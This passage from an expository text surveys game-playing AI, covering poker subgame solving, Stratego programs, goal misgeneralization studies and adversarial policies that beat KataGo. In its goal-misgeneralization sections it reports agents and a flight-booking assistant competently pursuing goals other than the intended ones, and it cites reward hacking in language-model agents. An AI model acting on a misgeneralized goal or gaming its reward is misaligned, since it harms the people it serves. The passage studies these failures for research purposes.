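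Safe subgame solving keeps a different record: how much the opponent earned with each hand under the old solution. For Ann, this was 3 chips with the ace and 0 with the queen. Ben looks for a strategy that doesn't let her earn more than that with either card. If he calls with probability $c$, the two conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{queen:}\quad & 2(1-c) - 2c \le 0,\\
\text{ace:}\quad & 2(1-c) + 4c \le 3.
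\end{aligned}$$

The queen's condition requires $c \ge 1/2$ and the ace's requires $c \le 1/2$, so Ben recovers the equilibrium exactly.

A program can enforce these conditions by solving a slightly larger game, in which Ann first looks at her hand and chooses whether to stop and take the recorded value of her hand or play on into the subgame. If Ben calls too rarely, Ann profits by playing on with queens, and if he calls too often, she profits by playing on with aces. Solving the larger game therefore pushes Ben toward a strategy that gives her no reason to play on with either hand.

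Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, built a program that does this at every decision in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player form of poker, each player has two private cards, the dealer reveals up to five public cards in stages, and players can bet any amount up to a cap. DeepStack works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats all of its own possible cards as equally likely and records a value for each hand the opponent might hold.
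2. When it has to act, it solves the next part of the game with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). This algorithm plays against itself over many iterations, shifts probability toward actions that would have done better, and averages the resulting strategies.
3. It picks an action at random, using the probabilities it computed for its actual cards, and discards the rest of the strategy.
4. It updates the probabilities of its own hands by Bayes' rule, as an observer would, and replaces the opponent's recorded values with those from the new solution. It does much the same when the dealer reveals cards.

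After the opponent acts, DeepStack changes nothing. The recorded values already limit what the opponent can gain with any hand, so the guarantee doesn't depend on guessing which cards lie behind a bet. (To save time, DeepStack does use such a guess at the start of some betting rounds, and one form of this shortcut gives up the guarantee if the guess is wrong.)

### A bound with a term for the network and a term for search

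On the early rounds, solving the rest of the game exactly would take far too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses a value network to estimate what follows. The network takes the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands as inputs, and estimates the value of every hand either player could hold. Each iteration of CFR changes these probabilities, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time.

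Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's values have an error below $\varepsilon$ and each decision uses $T$ iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The term $k_1\varepsilon$ is the price of the amortized part, the value network, and no amount of search reduces it. The term $k_2/\sqrt{T}$ is the price of stopping the search early, and halving it takes four times as many iterations. For example, suppose the network term is 20 and the search term is 60 after 1,000 iterations. The bound then falls from 80 to 50 at 4,000 iterations and to 26 at 100,000, but it never gets below 20.

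In the control tasks, planners that searched with inaccurate value functions sometimes did much worse than the policy alone. Here the damage grows at most in proportion to the value error. But $\varepsilon$ must bound the error in the values the solver uses, and a low average error on test situations doesn't guarantee that.

The theorem also doesn't cover the version of DeepStack that played. To act within five seconds on one graphics card, that version considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting all its chips. This reduces the lookahead from as many as $10^{17}$ decision points to about $10^7$ but breaks the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit has to come from tests.

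### The local-best-response test

Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a strategy for this form of poker, so Moravčík and colleagues used local best response, a simple opponent that uses the program's action probabilities to work out which cards the program is likely to have. It then chooses the best action from a short list, assuming nobody will bet again. A perfect best response would win at least as much, so local best response's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

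The table shows the most this opponent won under several settings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

| Strategy | How it chooses | Local best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | Precomputed table | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | Precomputed table | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | Precomputed table | 3,302 |
| Exact cards, few bet sizes | Precomputed table | 2,403 |
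| Fold every hand | Fixed rule | 750 |
| DeepStack | Search with a value network | −383 |

A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because they give up a whole big blind in half of the hands and half of one in the rest. The three competition programs lost more than four times as much to local best response. Local best response lost to DeepStack in every setting, so it found no weakness in DeepStack.

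The competition programs lose so much because their designers had to shrink the game before solving it. They reduced about $10^{160}$ situations to around $10^{14}$ by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets some other amount, the program has to treat it as one of the allowed sizes, so its estimate of the pot is wrong.

The "exact cards" strategy isolates the effect of bet sizes because it doesn't group hands at all. Its table takes up almost two terabytes, even with a lower cap on bets than the other programs had. The strategy allows only pot-sized and all-in bets. Local best response lost to it when restricted to those bets but won 2,403 when it could use 56 sizes.

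Like a trained policy, these precomputed strategies store the results of earlier optimization, but they are tables, not networks. The test therefore shows how badly a coarse table can fail, not how a trained network compares with search. It also doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is zero, since a more sophisticated opponent might still find a weakness.

Direct matches would not have revealed most of this exploitability. Slumbot and Act1 finished no more than 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand apart when they played each other, but local best response won about 700 thousandths more per hand from Slumbot than from Act1.

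DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand after an adjustment for luck. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

### Learning which beliefs matter

DeepStack's value network learned from millions of randomly generated situations, including random probabilities for the players' hands. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning to evaluate Go positions by placing stones at random, since most of the situations would never come up in play. DeepStack partly compensated for this with features and sampling rules that experts had designed for poker.

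ReBeL, built by Brown and colleagues, trains on the belief states it reaches in self-play. It starts from the opening belief state and solves a subgame of limited depth, using its value network to evaluate the belief states at the edge. The solution becomes a training example for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of those belief states and repeats the process. This is essentially AlphaZero's loop with belief states in place of board positions, and in games without hidden information it reduces to something very similar.

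ReBeL provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. In practice, it came close to an equilibrium in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. It also beat a top professional at heads-up no-limit hold'em, with much less built-in knowledge of poker than earlier programs.

A search can also stop early without a value network for belief states. Pluribus, which beat elite players at poker with more than two players, lets each player choose among several complete strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its depth limit. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this works. Suppose the opponent must choose between always rock, always paper and always scissors without seeing the searcher's move. The search no longer assigns a value of zero to playing rock every time, because the opponent would choose paper, so it can find the 40-40-20 mix. But Pluribus needs good strategies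 to choose from before the search begins, and the computation required grows in proportion to their number.

### What networks can do alone

A network can learn to randomize without any search, but training it against itself can make it cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if it plays rock too often, training pushes it toward paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Many researchers concluded that ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better results, doesn't work in games with hidden information. They developed elaborate alternatives such as fictitious play, which repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier strategies.

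Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that the simpler methods had mostly lacked good settings. A policy-gradient method called magnetic mirror descent shows what they need. At each step, it moves from the current policy $\pi_t$ to the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[q(a)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

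Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $\rho$ is a reference policy, such as choosing every action with equal probability. The penalty weighted by $\alpha$ discourages habits like Ben's constant folding, which gains nothing over calling and is far from an even mix. The penalty weighted by $1/\eta$ keeps each step small. Together, the two penalties can damp the cycles. Older policy-gradient methods have similar terms, but researchers often ran them with too little pressure toward randomness for these games.

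Rudolph and colleagues tested this on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly in less than two minutes. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four hidden-move variants of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex. Each has millions of situations that a player can tell apart. Over 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings, none of the four specialized methods outperformed the generic policy-gradient methods.

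This is the best evidence here on networks without search, because it measures exploitability directly instead of relying on results against particular opponents. But it compares ways of training a network, so it doesn't show how much search would have added. The games are also tiny compared with Stratego.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights another. DeepMind (2022) built DeepNash to play it with a trained network and no tree search, because the game tree is too large for MCTS. Its training method, one of the four that Rudolph and colleagues tested, steers the network toward a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash won 84% of its games against human players, but the best humans were stronger. Its record also doesn't measure how close it came to an equilibrium.

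Straka, Lisý and Schmid report a stronger result for a network without search in the online strategy game Generals.io. Two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They move simultaneously every half second and see only their own territory and the cells next to it. A public scoreboard shows each player's land and troop totals.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), the agent is a network with 15 million parameters. Its input includes the opponent's totals over the last 512 turns, which can indicate whether an unseen opponent is expanding or saving up for an attack. It trained for seven days on four GPUs, playing only against the current version of itself. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training objective included a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Early training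 games placed the bases close together, because a random player would almost never capture a distant base, and later games placed them farther apart as the agent improved.

Over two months on the game's public ladder, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. So a single network trained by simple self-play can reach superhuman strength at a game with hidden information, simultaneous moves and little time to think. But the strongest human won 26% of their games, and these results provide little evidence of how often an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent would win.

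### Adding search in Stratego

DeepStack and ReBeL can't easily handle Stratego because they need a probability for every hand or arrangement of pieces a player might have. Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). The paper's program, Ataraxos, samples arrangements instead of listing them all.

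Ataraxos first trains a network through self-play to choose moves and predict results. Training strongly encourages randomness and makes large updates early on, then reduces both. A second network, the belief network, then learns from these games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. To choose a move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces from the belief network, uses the first network to play out candidate moves under each arrangement, and estimates the moves' values. It then updates the policy once more, for the current decision only, and picks a move from the updated policy.

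This search makes a limited improvement to a policy that already randomizes, much as another round of training would, and doesn't solve the rest of the game. That avoids the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example, where the search had to find the right mix from values that were all equal. But DeepStack's theorem doesn't apply to this search, and its estimates depend on how well the belief network models the opponent.

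*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) had earlier presented another way to add search to a policy-gradient network. The method trains one extra network alongside the policy for the search to use.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% with draws counted as half. If the players were equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be about 1 in 3,900. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to beat three top players at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side.

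The match tested exploitability better than ordinary games do. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, and he had time to prepare between games and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Still, a person has few chances to find a weakness in 20 games. Go programs had also beaten the best humans before researchers trained opponents that could exploit those programs.

Ataraxos used search to choose every move after placing its pieces, so its match score doesn't show how strong its network would have been without search. Comparing it with DeepNash doesn't show this either, because the two programs differ in training as well as in their use of search. Training does explain most of the difference in cost. Ataraxos took a few thousand dollars to train, while earlier Stratego efforts had cost millions.

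## Trained policies in unfamiliar conditions

A trained policy can fail even when no opponent is looking for its weaknesses, because conditions may change after training. Training adjusts a policy only in situations that occur in the data, so two policies can score equally well in training but act differently elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that the choice between such policies depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its parameters' random starting values.

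### How rare cases leave the goal open

Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. If returns run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where the two goals require different behavior, and suppose training stops somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. The result can be a policy that pursues the wrong goal whenever

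$$\alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in the paper's experiments, which used ordinary training on randomly generated levels. In two of the three maze tasks, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

One remedy that has been tested is to concentrate training on levels with high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the policy gets there. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese, so training concentrates on them. In the corner task, this worked even when such mazes made up only 1% of levels. The method can fail when the best possible return is unknown. In a task with keys and chests, one version that estimated regret from the highest return seen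 so far did worse than ordinary training.

### When the best reward moves

A planner has an advantage when the reward changes, provided it knows about the change. Take a maze with two exits, worth 4 and 2 points, and a discount factor of 0.9 per step. From a square 3 steps from the first exit and 5 from the second, the exits are worth

$$4 \times 0.9^3 \approx 2.92 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times 0.9^5 \approx 1.18.$$

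If the first exit's reward drops to 1, its value from that square falls to 0.73. A planner given the new rewards recomputes and goes to the second exit, while a policy trained to go to the first keeps going there until someone retrains it.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues ran a harder version in which agents had to discover the change. The agents first trained throughout a small maze with these two exits. The first exit's reward then fell from 4 to 1, and the agents trained only in a small zone around that exit, which they couldn't leave. To do well, they had to change their route through the rest of the maze without having revisited it.

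Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model, kept heading for the first exit and collected 1 point instead of 2. Only one of three planners with learned models rerouted. It updated its value estimates at squares all over the maze, so the new reward affected them all. Another updated only the square it was on, which left its values outside the zone unchanged. The third had learned to predict two steps ahead while following its old route, so its predictions elsewhere were still based on that route. The two planners that didn't reroute mostly wandered back and forth without reaching either exit, and scored worse than Sarsa(λ).

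Planners with neural networks had similar trouble. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from images, on a simulated arm with two targets. When DreamerV2 kept its old training data, it continued to overestimate the reduced reward. When the researchers cleared that data, it learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports that MuZero adapted much better than Sarsa in a simple driving task but still fell well short of ideal replanning. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old data only locally. A planner that can search therefore adapts to a new reward only if the model and values it searches with are also updated.

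### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can also fail when the reward stays the same, because it learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and dodges monsters and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

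The agent often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin was in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a difference that may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score barely changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and Nguyen found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

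Langosco and colleagues also examined the value function that had guided the agent's training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall passable. The value function's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. As in Leela's chess network, the policy wasn't maximizing the values learned alongside it.

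More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In Shah and colleagues' version of the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But designers must know which feature to vary.

Shah and colleagues found other cases where a feature stayed fixed in training without anyone intending it:

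- In a grid world, agents collect apples for points and use shields to destroy monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.
- An agent that learned continuously got better at chopping trees until it had cleared the forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Its own progress had changed the conditions.
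- The language model Gopher saw ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the computer asks for their values before answering. When given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong thing

One of Shah and colleagues' agents failed in both ways. It had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner expertly and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its input included the points it was losing.

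Only the second failure looks like maximizing a different utility function, because the goal "follow the partner" predicts where that agent will go on a new map. One could also invent a utility function for the stuck agent, such as a reward for standing wherever it happened to stand, but only after watching it.

Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$:

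$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over simple goals $R$, such as reaching a particular square. The second averages over fixed rules $d$ that choose a move based on what is in front of the agent. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. In tests on scripted paths in a small grid, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed. It gave 7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. In complex environments, the sums quickly become impossible to compute.

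In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether trained agents behave as if they had a utility function in new situations. They trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape in a maze, or one and then another, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. If an agent has stable preferences, it should be possible to give each object a score, like an Elo rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks each object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, though nothing in training required consistent choices between objects. These policies therefore acted much as if they had stable preferences, but the test included no gambles, which a test of expected utility would need.

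The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. Retrained agents still favored features of their first target, even when the second target lacked them. The network's own tendencies also mattered, and shape generally influenced choices more than color did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, going by color rather than shape. It is hard to predict which feature a policy will favor.

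### Robots and language models

Many recent robot policies take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They do very well on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested three policies that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO and found that their success rates fell sharply when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that when the instruction named a new target, the robots almost always carried out the original task. They may have been competently pursuing the wrong goal, or they may simply have been replaying stored movements, which could also explain a robot reaching for a moved object's old position.

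Average scores can hide this because many test variations change neither the layout nor the task. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that the OpenVLA policy scores 0.52 out of 1 on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the cases with moved objects or changed tasks. The paper's training method rearranges the recorded demonstrations so that layouts and tasks vary separately, and the resulting policy has the best results so far among policies of this kind.

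Other newer policies also do better. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA succeeds 15.6% of the time on LIBERO-Plus and the newer MergeVLA 72.0%. The policy *APT* (2026) succeeds 96.1% of the time on the original tasks, 80.1% with changed layouts and 63.1% when the robot starts in a different position.

Making a task easier can also cause failures. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that Atari agents did much worse on simplified versions of the games they had trained on, while people did not.

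*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which training a language model on one set of questions eliminates its accuracy on an identical set with a different label. The researchers taught a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered accuracy on the B questions from 0.40 to zero. The model could still have answered the B questions as Bob, but training had led it to respond as Alice. The experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible but does not show that it is common.

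In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), some language-model agents did very badly at first on a grid world designed to test distribution shift, then improved steadily through reinforcement learning. The newest models can also work out unfamiliar rules while they act, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

### Policies that store a way of learning

A network with memory can change its behavior without changing its parameters. In meta-training, each episode uses a new task drawn from some range, and the network must infer the task from experience. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that this pushes the network toward Bayes-optimal behavior: updating beliefs by Bayes' rule and acting on them to get the highest expected return.

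A coin shows why. Each episode uses a coin with a different probability of heads $\mu$, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and the network predicts every flip. Its average logarithmic loss is lowest if it predicts heads with probability

$$\int_0^1 \mu\, p(\mu \mid \text{flips so far})\, d\mu = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. After seven heads in eight flips, it should say 80%. Nobody gives the network Bayes' rule or the prior, since the choice of training coins supplies the prior. In tasks with slot machines, the same pressure rewards exploration.

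*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and slot-machine tasks. The two behaved alike and had a similar computational structure, so that each could approximately simulate the other. This is strong evidence that an amortized policy can store a way of adapting as well as fixed responses. Such a policy can come close to expected-utility maximization without explicit search, within the range of tasks it was trained on.

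Outside that range, even a perfect copy of the Bayesian solution can fail. Suppose the training coins all had a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network is now given one that lands heads 90 times in 100. A Bayesian with the training prior would still put the chance of heads on the next flip at only about 59%, because that prior rules out any coin above 0.6. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, so they don't become more careful when they lack knowledge. A real network might not even match this Bayesian, since its training didn't include such sequences. The sphere-visiting agent is a practical example of such a failure. It had learned to adapt by copying its partner, which worked as long as the partner knew the order.

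### A planner with the wrong utility function

Explicit search doesn't protect against a wrong goal if the goal itself comes from learning. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from Alice's past flight bookings, then searches the available flights for the one with the highest utility. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant instead learns weights of 1, −5 and 2. Both sets explain why she once chose the first of these flights:

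| Flight | Alice's utility | Learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, nonstop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Suppose the assistant must now choose between two nonstop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice's utilities are −4 and −12, but the learned ones are 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight. It maximizes its utility function perfectly, and a more thorough search would only make it better at finding flights she dislikes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about planners with a biased reward model, which can pursue the wrong goal more competently when they predict the world more accurately.

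Planners that set their own intermediate targets can also choose impossible ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests adding a learned estimator that rejects targets the agent can't reach.

Another safeguard, which works for both policies and planners, is to keep every goal that fits the training data and ask a person when those goals would lead to different actions. The assistant would then ask Alice before booking the night flight. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent that acts only when all the goals support the same action may be too cautious to be useful. In Trinh and Nguyen's CoinRun experiments, asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their own internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes.

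## Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

In a game, an opponent can steer a trained policy into unfamiliar situations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained adversarial policies, which learn to beat one particular program rather than to play well in general. Their best adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human, but the adversary itself loses to amateurs.

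In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move once placed. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group is removed from the board. A player can pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. The player with more area wins, counting both their stones and the empty points they surround.

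### Training against a fixed victim

KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a second network, the adversary, in games against it. They trained only on the adversary's turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

They also changed the adversary's search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply well. If $s_a$ is the position after the adversary's move $a$, $s_{ab}$ is the position after the reply $b$, and $V$ is the adversary's chance of winning, the search is looking for

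$$\max_a \min_b V(s_{ab}).$$

The adversary's search instead draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network $\pi_K$, so it is looking for

$$\max_a \sum_b \pi_K(b \mid s_a)\,V(s_{ab}).$$

Suppose a trap wins the game if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo answers it. An ordinary search gives the trap a value of 0. If KataGo's policy ignores the trap 90% of the time, the adversary's search gives it 0.9.

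This requires running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not seeing its parameters. The forecast is less accurate when KataGo searches, because its replies then come from the search. Simulating that search inside the adversary's search would fix this, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the main experiments used the network's forecast instead.

A network with random parameters would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little. The adversary therefore first trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

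### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It takes one corner of the board and scatters a few stones over the rest, which KataGo dominates. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, most of these stones stay on the board, and an empty area scores only if it borders a single color. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game, and KataGo's largest areas score no points because they border both colors.

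In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86. Passing would have been reasonable if that prediction had been right, so the error was in the value estimate, not the choice of action. The adversary's value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%, so a network can evaluate these positions accurately if it is trained on them.

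A little search nearly eliminates the problem. With 16 visits per move, KataGo lost only 8% of games, even when the adversary simulated its search. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing when that could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule hurts KataGo in some positions where passing is best because every other move loses stones, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

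### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, and it found a much more serious weakness. The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary slowly encircles the ring from the outside. When the ring has no liberties left, the adversary captures it and wins the game.

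In one typical game, the adversary began the inner group on move 20 and the outer wall on move 74. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring with a move that the researchers say a person might find after a few months of play, but it played elsewhere.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Experiments support the view that the ring shape causes the error, since changing the color of one stone can break the ring and greatly change the network's evaluation without changing who is winning.

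The table gives the adversary's win rate as KataGo searches more. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing rule. Without that rule, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. The last two rows are based on so few games that the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

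Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A version trained with about half that computation already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

### A circle that ratings cannot describe

Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it playing both black and white. Over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search wrongly modeled its human opponents as KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much.

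The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats humans, and humans beat the adversary. Researchers call such results non-transitive, and no set of Elo ratings can fit them. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above KataGo and far above every human, but its games against people put it near the bottom of the scale.

The same result gives a lower bound on exploitability. If each side plays both colors equally often, two perfect players would each win half their games, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least $0.973 - 0.5 = 0.473$ wins per game, out of a possible 0.5. In Go, unlike in poker, a perfect player can be completely predictable without being exploitable, so the adversary can win more than half its games only if KataGo makes mistakes.

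### Why more search corrects the error only in part

For most of a game that it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the ring, which by then has usually been beyond saving for several moves.

Search helps only once it reaches positions where the loss is obvious. If a line of play stops earlier, the same value network evaluates the final position and rates the ring as safe. Averaging over many positions doesn't cancel these errors, because nearly all of them are overestimates of the ring's safety. If the policy network also gives the saving move a low prior, the search may hardly examine it.

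Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with more search on ten positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. Each position was its last chance to win. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The improvement is substantial, but the positions came from games against an older adversary that had trained only against shallow searches.

The final adversary had trained against searches of up to 131,072 visits and learned to set deeper traps. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance in games it lost at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after in games it lost at ten million visits. If five moves are plausible at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of lines by 25. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all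 five.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

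The adversary itself transfers less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. Even the best humans almost never beat these programs by normal play. The adversary's search still simulated KataGo's replies, so it constantly mispredicted its new opponents' moves.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) had independently used a similar method, called approximate best response, against a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, their attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Nobody has tested the copy against humans, and estimates of its strength range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The result still shows that the problem isn't unique to KataGo.

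### Three attempts at a defense

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, starting with one that KataGo's developers had already adopted. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, had begun from positions with rings. This cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. But further training against the defended program raised the adversary's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defense.

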